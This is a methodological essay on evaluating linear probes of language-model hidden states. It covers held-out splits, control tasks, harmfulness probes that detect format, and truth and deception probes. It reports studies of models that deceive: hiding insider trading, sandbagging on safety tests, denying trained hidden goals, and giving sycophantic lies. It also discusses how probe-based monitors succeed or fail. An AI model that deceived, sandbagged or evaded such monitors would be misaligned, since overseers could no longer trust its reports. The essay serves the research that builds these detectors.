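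The linear probe that works best on questions from the dataset used to fit it isn't always the best on another dataset. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model's hidden states reveal if its own answer to a trivia question is correct. LDA was the best linear probe on questions from the dataset used for fitting. But on another dataset, PopQA, the difference of means reached an AUC of 0.67 with one model, compared with 0.60 for LDA.

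### Fit, choose, report

The usual procedure divides the data into three parts:

1. Fit a probe at every layer on the first part.
2. Score all the probes on the second part and keep the best layer.
3. Score that one probe on the third part and report the result.

Suppose the engineers use 100 prompts for fitting, 50 for choosing and 50 for reporting, with equal numbers of each kind. If the labels meant nothing, the AUC on 50 prompts would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

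$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}=\sqrt{\frac{51}{12\times 25\times 25}}\approx 0.08$$

The best of 32 independent layers would then typically score about 0.67. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the bias is always upwards. The third part removes this bias because the engineers use those prompts only once.

The same formula gives an error bar. On 50 test prompts, guessing produces AUCs between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of cases, so a score of 0.65 would be weak evidence of any difference. With 200 test prompts, the range narrows to 0.42–0.58. If the prompts include rewordings of the same question, the engineers should compute the error bar by resampling whole questions rather than individual prompts.

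Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on 20,000 questions, chose the layer using another 2,000, and tested on a further 2,000. They compared each test score with 1,000 scores on shuffled labels. Their best probes, which were small neural networks, scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on the questions used to choose the layer and between 0.69 and 0.76 on the test questions. Choosing the layer by its score probably explains some of the drop, although the two sets also differed in how many answers they included per question.

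They also measured how much worse a probe does when it uses only the directions with the largest values, much as a PCA plot does. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe using all 2,304 numbers in each hidden state had an AUC of 0.76. With only the top two directions, the AUC was 0.58, about a third of the original advantage over chance. On PopQA, the advantage fell sharply below 256 directions, and with two directions the probe did no better than chance. A plot could therefore have missed most of what the probe found.

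A layer where a probe scores well on held-out data similar to its training data may still be a poor choice. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes were almost perfect on similar held-out statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements ("is not in") was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. An engineer who chose the earliest layer with a near-perfect score would have found a direction that scores true statements higher in plain sentences but lower in sentences with "not".

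### What the held-out examples should differ in

How much a probe's score on new examples can show depends on how those examples differ from the ones used to fit it. The splits below are listed roughly from the easiest test to the hardest.

| What is held out | What a high score rules out | Claims it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | A direction that fits only the noise in the first sample | Difference |
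| Whole questions | Recognition of particular questions | Difference, generality to similar questions |
| Whole datasets | Features peculiar to one dataset | Generality, part of content |
| Paraphrases | Dependence on exact wording | Content, generality to new wording |
| Pairs matched on everything but the concept | Any property that the pairs share | Content |

No train/test split can show on its own whether separation changed from one model to another. That requires comparing the two models with either a frozen or a refit probe. The splits also don't test whether a model uses the information the probe finds.

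Random splits go wrong when examples come in families, so Bhandari and colleagues, who sampled 32 answers to each question, split by question.

Holding out a whole dataset is a harder test for a probe, since datasets differ in topic, format, length and author at once. They can still share a confound, though. In *Rift* (2026), a fairly severe test by the table's order, a probe fitted on lies about geography separated lies about science and history from honest answers with an AUC of 1.0. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template instead of deception.

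Testing a probe on paraphrases can reveal failures that testing it on new topics misses. Zolfaghari's probes, for example, worked on new subjects but were barely better than guessing on reworded questions. This could mean that the old direction no longer fitted, or that the hidden states separated the groups less clearly. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the second explanation by fitting new probes on altered text. They added typos to true and false statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged their word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. On simple statements in their original form, the probes had AUCs of at least 0.96. The AUCs fell as the text became less like ordinary writing, even on exam questions that the model had answered correctly.

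Matched pairs test the content claim most directly. The engineers could take a page that answers the question and replace the answering sentence with another of the same length and layout. If a probe still separates the two versions, neither the chapter nor the numbered steps can explain it. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues show how much such a control can matter in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. Their detector of deliberate underperformance, which used numerical representations of the text rather than hidden states, had learned to tell models apart. It caught 89% of cases when the deceptive and honest texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when they came from the same model.

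When exact pairs are impractical, researchers can balance the labels. Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether the word was appropriate. Each word followed correct and wrong answers equally often, so even if wrong answers tend to be longer, length can't predict whether the added word fits. These probes did worse than ordinary correctness probes on familiar questions in two of three models, but better in five of six tests on other datasets. That would be expected if the ordinary probes had relied on features of one dataset. But the two kinds of probe also took their input from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

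### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well by recognising individual inputs and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

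$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on ELMo had an accuracy of 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network was slightly more accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but it also reached 92.8% on the random one, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

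Suppose the engineers have 20 questions in ten wordings each, split the 200 prompts at random and find that a probe is 95% accurate. For a control task, they toss a coin for each question and use the result to label all ten wordings. A new probe gets 90% of these labels right, because the training set includes other wordings of the same questions. The selectivity is 5 points. If they split by question instead, the control accuracy has to fall to about 50%, since nothing predicts a new coin toss. If the probe for the real label still scores 85%, its selectivity is 35 points. The second result is much better evidence, although the accuracy is lower.

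Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. The objection is fair and limits what selectivity can show. High selectivity makes memorisation of words a poor explanation for the probe's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a confound such as layout, which a probe can detect in unseen inputs.

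Researchers can design a control around the confound they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help if copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. The engineers could similarly shuffle labels within each chapter of the manual. If the pages within each chapter all have the same label, shuffling changes nothing, and the data can't show whether a probe detects grounding or chapter.

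### What the text alone can predict

Another useful comparison is a classifier that never sees the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, fits classifiers to simple features of the input, such as short strings of letters or words, and treats their score as a floor. The share of the remaining room that a probe recovers is

$$\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

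where the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input.

For an influential collection of true and false statements, the floor was near chance on most datasets, but it was 0.97 to 0.99 for comparisons such as which of two numbers is larger. Probes fitted and tested on those comparisons therefore show little beyond the wording. When Garg fitted the text classifier on the comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49. Wording can't easily explain why the published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer, which closes (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the text classifier's score and a perfect one.

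A set of probes for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status gave weaker evidence. The probes were between 94% and 98% accurate, but simple features of the conversation alone gave 92% to 98%. The conversations came from models instructed to play users with these attributes, so the text itself contained the cues. The published scores therefore can't settle whether the model represents its users.

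The engineers can easily run the same comparison. The accuracy of a classifier given only the length of each page, or only its chapter, is a baseline for that confound.

A probe that beats every such baseline shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also fail on new data even though the model has the relevant information. Both possibilities matter in the most thorough recent test of harmfulness probes.

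### When a harmfulness probe detects format

Several studies had plotted the hidden states of malicious and benign prompts and found clear separation. Others had proposed probes as safety filters that need little compute. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the last token's hidden state at the last layer and fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either group.

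The malicious prompts came from seven datasets: AdvBench, HarmBench, BeaverTailsEval, ForbiddenQuestions, JailbreakBench, StrongReject and MaliciousInstruct. The benign ones came from two sets of general instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, and two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions. The team used at most 500 prompts from each dataset.

| Prompts tested | Correct label | Share classified correctly |
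|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the datasets used for fitting | Both | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly, unseen | Benign | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench, unseen | Malicious | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench, unseen | Malicious | 0.4–43.4% |
| Malicious prompts with the harm removed | Benign | 8–37% |
| The same harmless prompts, reworded | Benign | 82.7–100% |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | Benign | About 20–60% |

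To test the probes on unseen datasets, the team fitted each one on Alpaca and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. With the larger Gemma model and ForbiddenQuestions, the probe was 99.4% accurate on data from the datasets used to fit it. At the threshold it had learned, however, it flagged none of the HarmBench prompts as malicious and about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. A different threshold might have helped, and an AUC for HarmBench against Dolly would have shown how much.

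Grammar is one plausible explanation. Alpaca consists largely of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, so a probe could separate the two almost perfectly by distinguishing instructions from questions. It would then classify most HarmBench and AdvBench prompts as benign, because they are mainly instructions too.

Wang and colleagues tested how much wording mattered. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets and usually above 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of malicious prompts while keeping the structure, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about bread. Probes fitted on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing, the probes classified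 most of them as benign. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process.

The choice of layer made little difference. Probes at the first, middle and last layers were all at least 94% accurate on familiar data and at most 46% accurate on AdvBench. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the harmless versions too. Base models gave similar results to instruction-tuned models, so a sharp separation of malicious and benign prompts in a tuned model isn't evidence that alignment training produced it.

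The team also made PCA plots for three of the models. The malicious prompts and their harmless counterparts clustered together, while the unseen datasets formed separate clusters. If the plots had shown only the original malicious and benign prompts, readers could easily have thought the gap between them reflected harmfulness. Adding the harmless counterparts, which share the malicious prompts' structure, exposed the confound. The engineers can run the same check by plotting pages from the troubleshooting chapter, with the answer removed, in a third colour. If those points fall among the pages that do answer the question, the separation between the clouds reflects something other than grounding.

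However, the hidden states may still distinguish harm from its imitation despite the overlap. A difference with low variance might not be visible in the plot. The probes weren't fitted to detect it either, because none of the harmless prompts used for fitting had the structure of the malicious ones. A further test would be to fit a probe to separate malicious prompts from their harmless versions, then score it on pairs that weren't used for fitting.

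Some evidence suggests that such a probe could work. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the malicious prompts and at least 99.8% of the benign ones. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) also reports that prompts designed to elicit aligned behaviour make hidden states more separable, even when the surface content stays the same. The failure in the harmfulness study therefore comes from the probes and the data used to fit them, and is little evidence about whether the models can recognise harm.

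### Do truth and deception probes transfer?

Recent studies appear to disagree on whether linear probes for honesty still work on held-out data. Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, fitted probes on simple examples of honesty and deception and tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. The AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged them insufficient as a robust defence.

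Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied the same basic method to Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe on hidden states from the same statements, presented after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. With the standard instructions, the mean AUC across ten deception datasets was 0.689. The AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie. On known facts from the MASK benchmark, where the model lies under pressure, it was 0.374, meaning the probe scored honest answers above lies more often than not.

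Probes fitted directly on each dataset had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The hidden states therefore encoded the difference between honest and deceptive responses, or something closely tied to it, but the general probe used the wrong direction. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 3%. Picking the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797. This selection inflates the figure, so it is better read as an upper bound.

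Azizian and colleagues found similar limits with probes for answer correctness on seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but mostly not to biology or mathematics. Performance also dropped sharply when they were fitted on six datasets and tested on the seventh. The probe directions for different tasks were often nearly perpendicular. In a t-SNE plot, the hidden states clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by correctness.

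Azizian and colleagues take the plot as support for their view that truthfulness depends on the task. The plot is weak support, because a plot dominated by topic can hide a shared direction for correctness. The probes' failure to transfer between tasks is better evidence, because transfer tests check the probes' predictions rather than the layout of the points.

The perpendicular directions are less conclusive than they seem, too. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, replace the ordinary cosine between two probes with

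$$\cos_{\Sigma}(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give. Suppose the hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.1, and the probes have weights of (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is −0.92, which suggests almost opposite directions. But the second coordinate hardly varies, so the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.95. In the experiments, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

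Ying and colleagues also tested transfer between five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes fitted on one kind generally worked on the others. They failed, with an AUC of about 0.55 (barely above chance), on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the prompt asked for dishonest statements, where true statements counted as lies because they went against the user's expectations.

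A probe fitted on all the domains together did well on all of them. So one direction can work for many kinds of honesty, even if probes fitted on a single kind don't find it. But the joint probe had seen examples from every domain, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie. Single-domain probes can find a mixture of general and specific directions, and whether they transfer depends on which of these also matter in the test data, which reconciles much of the evidence.

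More varied data may help. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of truthful and false statements, balancing the labels and controlling for length and the number of messages. They then tested their probes on models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. This is an unusually demanding test of the content claim because the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another, so the label can't be inferred from the text alone.

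The probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models. The other three scored 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63. These probes were small transformers that read several layers and tokens, so they show what information the hidden states contain, but not that a single direction is enough to separate the denials. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This simple method did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes.

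The worst score may be partly due to incorrect labels. The model had learned to underperform at mathematics, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence that it may not have believed it had this goal when it denied having it. Once an example of the behaviour appeared in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose to 0.93. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises the same concern about many test models, which may not hold the beliefs that researchers assume they are lying about. A probe that disagrees with such labels may be right, but the score counts every disagreement as an error.

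Even successful transfer doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe detects. Ying and colleagues pushed hidden states along their general truth direction and found that the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers. Directions specific to one domain improved its preference for correct answers, although they were less useful for prediction in other domains.

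## Comparing a model before and after training

A probe that separates the engineers' two kinds of page describes one model, but their claim is about the difference between the model before and after training. The usual evidence for such a claim is a pair of side-by-side plots. These can look identical even if training moved every hidden state, and very different even if training didn't change the relation between the two groups.

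### What PCA plots show after a rotation

Suppose training rotates the whole space, so that each hidden state $x$ becomes $Qx$, where $Q$ is a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles. The covariance matrix $S$ becomes $QSQ^{\top}$. If $a$ was a principal component before training, $Qa$ is one afterwards, with the same eigenvalue:

$$QSQ^{\top}(Qa)=QSa=\lambda\,Qa$$

A state's coordinate on the new axis is then

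$$(Qa)^{\top}(Qx-Q\bar{x})=a^{\top}(x-\bar{x})$$

which was also its coordinate on the old one. If the engineers fit PCA separately to each model, the two plots match dot for dot, apart from possible mirror images. t-SNE and UMAP can't reveal the rotation either, since it preserves every distance.

A frozen probe, fit before training and applied unchanged afterwards, can fail on the same data. In the worked example on PCA, topic had a variance of 100, and honesty was +1 or −1 with a noise of 0.1. If training rotates the states by 40 degrees in the plane of topic and honesty, the probe still uses the old honesty coordinate, which now contains 0.77 times the honesty value plus or minus 0.64 times the topic value. The gap between the groups shrinks from 2 to 1.53, while topic adds a standard deviation of 6.4, so the AUC falls from 1 to about 0.57. A probe refit on the rotated states performs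 as well as the original did before training.

The angle alone doesn't determine how badly the frozen probe does. If the same 40-degree rotation had mixed honesty with a coordinate that hardly varies, the AUC would have stayed at 1.

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so a rotation of the whole space is an extreme case. Partial rotations do occur. In Olmo 3, for example, the moral-content directions rotated by 40 degrees.

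### What a constant shift does to a joint plot

Now suppose training adds the same vector $c$, of length 10, to every hidden state. The engineers run their 200 prompts through both models and fit one PCA to all 400 states. The joint mean lies halfway between the two models, so every state moves 5 units away from it along $c$, in one direction for the old model and the other for the new one. Ignoring a tiny correction for sample size, the joint covariance matrix is

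$$S_{\text{joint}}=S+\tfrac{1}{4}cc^{\top}$$

and the shift adds a variance of $10^2/4=25$ along $c$. In the worked example, format also has a variance of 25. Any slightly longer shift in an otherwise unused direction would therefore push format off the plot and put the two models in separate bands. A joint t-SNE plot may show two islands for a similar reason. The shift adds 100 to the squared distance between states from different models and nothing to distances within a model.

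Such a picture looks like a reorganisation, but the relation between honest and dishonest inputs is exactly what it was:

$$(x_{\text{honest}}+c)-(x_{\text{dishonest}}+c)=x_{\text{honest}}-x_{\text{dishonest}}$$

Separate PCA plots don't show the shift at all, because each fit subtracts its own model's mean.

Researchers can also fit the axes to the old model and use them for both models. The table compares the three choices of axes for the shift and for a rotation that turns the topic direction 90 degrees into an unused dimension.

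| Axes fitted to | After the rotation | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Each model separately | Identical plots | Identical plots |
| Both models jointly | A cross, with one arm for each model | Two bands or clouds, one for each model |
| The old model only | The new model's dots lose their spread along topic | The new model's dots all move together, or stay put if the shift is perpendicular to the plot |

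A joint plot puts both models on the same scale. If the engineers subtract each model's own mean before the joint fit, they remove the constant shift and can compare the gaps between the colours directly. The plot still leaves out low-variance concepts, and a rotation can still change it. Without the subtraction, the plot mostly shows whether the two models' hidden states differ, which they will after almost any training. Zolfaghari's control models, fine-tuned on random subsets of unrelated data, were almost perfectly separable.

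The shift may still affect what the model does. If $c$ pushes later layers towards declining, the model could decline more questions of every kind, even though it distinguishes answered from unanswered ones just as well as before.

### Frozen and refit probes together

If training shifts every hidden state by a constant vector $c$, the scores from a frozen probe with weights $w$ all change by $w^{\top}c$, so their order and the AUC stay the same. Accuracy can still fall sharply because it depends on the cutoff. For example, if the shift moves the honesty values from −1 and +1 to +1 and +3, a probe with its cutoff at zero labels everything honest. With groups of equal size, its accuracy is 50%, while its AUC is still 1. Reporting the frozen probe's accuracy and AUC along with the refit probe's score narrows down what happened.

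| Refit AUC | Frozen AUC | Frozen accuracy at the old cutoff | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The old direction and cutoff still work |
| High | High | Low | Scores moved along the old direction |
| High | Low | Low | The useful direction moved, or something with more variance now lies along the old one |
| Low | Low | Low | The distinction became weaker, or is no longer linear |

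All of this assumes that the probe scored well before training and that both models received identical text. If the engineers record hidden states from the models' replies, the replies will differ, and the probe may detect the new wording rather than a new representation of the old input.

Refit probes have blind spots of their own. An AUC that was 1 before training can't rise, even if the gap between the groups grows sixfold, as it did in the worked example. A poor method of fitting can also produce an apparent change. Take the same example, in which honesty went from ±1 to ±6, and use the difference of means with 100 prompts in each group. Chance differences in topic typically separate the group means by $10\sqrt{2/100}$, or 1.4, which is nearly as much as the true gap in honesty of 2. On new prompts, the typical AUCs are:

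| | States before training | States after training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction fitted before training | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Direction fitted after training | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Much of the information about honesty was already in the hidden states before training, since the direction found after training scores 0.88 on the old states. Someone who compared only the two refit scores, 0.58 before training and 1.00 after, would miss this and conclude that training had made honesty readable. Logistic regression, which can ignore topic, would score almost 1 in all four cells.

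Testing each probe on both models is worth the small extra effort. If each probe works only on its own model, the direction probably moved. If the new probe works on both models but the old probe works only on the old model, the old probe relied at least partly on something that training removed or obscured. If neither probe detects the distinction in the old model but the new probe detects it in the new model, the claim that training made the distinction readable is much stronger.

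When fine-tuning seems to have destroyed something in a model, frozen probes are a natural way to test whether it is still there. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, after which it was much less likely to admit that it couldn't answer a question. They fitted probes on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned model. The AUC stayed high, and it was also high for probes refitted on the fine-tuned model. After only 60 steps of training on suitable examples, the model largely went back to admitting when it couldn't answer.

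Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damaged the model's expression of uncertainty but left the underlying awareness intact. The frozen probes support the view that the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions survived. "Awareness" is a stronger claim, because the probes' labels describe the question rather than what the model is aware of. A probe that relied on the typical wording of unanswerable questions would still work after fine-tuning too. The quick recovery fits their explanation, but a model might also learn to decline from scratch in a few steps if the cues are easy to detect.

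A frozen probe needs more caution if researchers used its score as a training signal. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that the original probe stayed largely reliable as long as training couldn't adjust the hidden states directly to change its score. It also found that refit linear probes recovered the concept in most settings.

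### Cosines and measures of the whole space

The cosine between the directions found before and after training doesn't measure how well either direction separates the groups or how much the states vary along each. This is why a cosine of 0.77 went with an AUC of 0.57 in one version of the rotation and 1 in the other. Sampling error also affects the cosine. In the difference-of-means example, the two fitted directions have a cosine of about 0.86, even though honesty lies along exactly the same direction in both models.

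*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a public version trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Probes separated 200 mathematical problems from 200 factual questions with an AUC of 1.00 in both models. But the two models' difference-of-means directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 across the 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.17.

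For comparison, difference of means and logistic regression, applied to the same model, found directions with an average cosine of 0.85 and a minimum of about 0.73. Directions can evidently differ somewhat and still give near-perfect separation, but not by enough to account for a cosine of 0.45. Still, two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so much of the old direction survived. Testing the old probe on the trained model without refitting it would show whether it still works.

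It is less clear what the directions represent. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts had an AUC of 0.99, so vocabulary alone nearly separates the two labels. Nabi accordingly describes the result as a separation of the two task groups, not as a general "reasoning" direction. Nabi also didn't train the second model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning from any other differences in how the two models were made.

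Measures on the full space compare the hidden states without any labels. The simplest runs the same inputs through both models and averages how far each state turned. Nabi calls it drift:

$$\text{drift}=1-\text{average of}\ \cos\left(x_{\text{before}},\,x_{\text{after}}\right)$$

In Nabi's models, drift rose from 0.01 at the first layer to 0.51 at the last. Drift can come from a constant shift as well as from a rotation. If every state moves by the same vector of length 10, a state of length 10 perpendicular to that vector has a cosine of 0.71 with its old value and a drift of 0.29, although its position relative to the other states hasn't changed.

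Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this. Put the centred hidden states of the two models into matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row for each prompt. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 after any rotation or constant shift, so it correctly treats the arrangement of the prompts as unchanged. But like PCA, it depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance. If training completely erased honesty from the worked example and left topic and format alone, CKA would still be about 0.99995.

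CKA and drift are useful for locating the layers that training altered most, where comparing probes may be worthwhile. Neither a high CKA nor a high drift can show whether a particular concept changed.

| Measure | What it can show | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Refit probes | Whether some direction separates the groups in each model | Whether the direction moved |
| Frozen probe, AUC | Whether the old direction still ranks the groups correctly | A common shift of all scores, and any new direction |
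| Frozen probe, accuracy | Whether the old cutoff still works too | Why it stopped working |
| Cosine of directions | The angle between them | Variance along them, and how well they separate |
| Transfer both ways | Whether either model's direction works on the other | Whether the models use it |
| Drift | How far individual states turned | Which concepts the movement affected |
| CKA | Whether the overall arrangement changed | Rotations, constant shifts and low-variance concepts |

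### Control runs

Training in general can change any of these numbers, so the engineers also need to fine-tune the same starting model on unrelated text for the same number of steps. A closer control would use the same manuals without the examples of admitting that the page has no answer, which keeps the subject matter and layout but removes what supposedly produced the change.

They also need to repeat both kinds of run with different random seeds. Suppose the refit AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.92 after the real fine-tuning, and to 0.88, 0.89 and 0.91 in three control runs. Most of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself. The remaining 0.01 to 0.04 is hard to tell from chance, because the controls themselves differ by up to 0.03. Without the controls, the engineers would have attributed the full 0.12 to their examples of declining.

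The engineers should also run two easier checks on the cosines. They can split the prompts in half and compare the directions from the two halves within one model, which shows how much of the disagreement is sampling error. They should also compute the directions with shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for both models. Because both models get the same prompts, chance differences between the groups appear in both, and even meaningless directions can have a high cosine.

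A study that finds no change needs evidence that its method could have detected one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) fitted probes for reasoning errors at 13 checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run. The probes' AUC curves across layers were nearly identical from checkpoint to checkpoint, with a peak of 0.83, while the share of problems the model solved on the first try rose from 58% to 61%. As a positive control, the study used the same procedure to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 at the output token.

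Including this control is better than reporting the flat curves alone, but a constant shift would be enough to tell early from late checkpoints. The control therefore shows that the procedure can detect that training happened, though a change in how the model represents errors might be much subtler. A closer positive control would use a model whose error signal researchers had deliberately strengthened or weakened.

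### Post-training kept truth directions and changed refusal directions

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions further trained only to imitate worked examples, and with Instruct versions that had completed post-training. The comparisons mainly use Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

To find a direction for truth, the team used simple statements such as "The city of New York is in the United States." Each prompt contained four labelled examples and a final statement for the model to judge. The team took the difference between the mean last-token hidden states for true and false statements. The resulting directions had high cosine similarity across the base, imitation-trained and Instruct models.

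They then computed the direction on five datasets and tested it on a sixth in two ways. They used it as a probe, and they added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state to see whether this changed the model's answers. They scored the second test so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the model moved all the way to the opposite answer. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model | Effect of Instruct direction on Instruct model | Effect of base direction on Instruct model |
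|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The frozen probe was at most 2.3 percentage points worse than the Instruct model's own probe and up to 3.8 points better. The base model's direction also changed the Instruct model's answers about as strongly as the Instruct model's own direction did. The effects were even closer for the imitation-trained model, differing by at most 0.02. This is strong evidence that post-training left the truth direction for such statements nearly unchanged.

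However, the cities row shows that other things can change even when the truth direction doesn't. The same base probe was 81% accurate on the base model and 96% accurate on the Instruct model. The true and false statements may lie further apart along the old direction, or their scores may have shifted so that the probe's cutoff divides them better. We can't tell which, because the paper reports accuracy instead of AUC. A researcher who plotted the city statements before and after post-training might well see the two groups move apart even though the truth direction had stayed the same.

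The truth tests transferred only from the base model to the later ones. In another experiment, Du and colleagues copied hidden states for factual statements in both directions between the base and post-trained models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Testing only one direction would have missed this difference. They interpret it to mean that post-training kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

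Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, and the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both later models. When they used it to influence refusals in the later models, it was generally much less effective than those models' own directions, although it had some effect in the imitation-trained one. Earlier work had found that refusal directions transferred the other way, from Instruct models to base models.

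The team chose the refusal direction by testing a candidate from every layer and token position and keeping the most effective one. If the best layer or position differs between models, part of the low cosine similarity may come from comparing different places in the network. The poor transfer is harder to explain this way. The truth and refusal results also serve as rough controls for each other. Because the models and training were largely the same, a general effect of post-training or a generally insensitive method can't easily explain why the truth direction persisted while the refusal direction did not.

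### A model that learned to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models in a situation where a false answer could get a higher reward than an honest one. In each problem, the model is given some facts and rules and has to determine whether a certain conclusion follows. It can answer "derivable" and give a proof, or "underivable" and list everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or the list.

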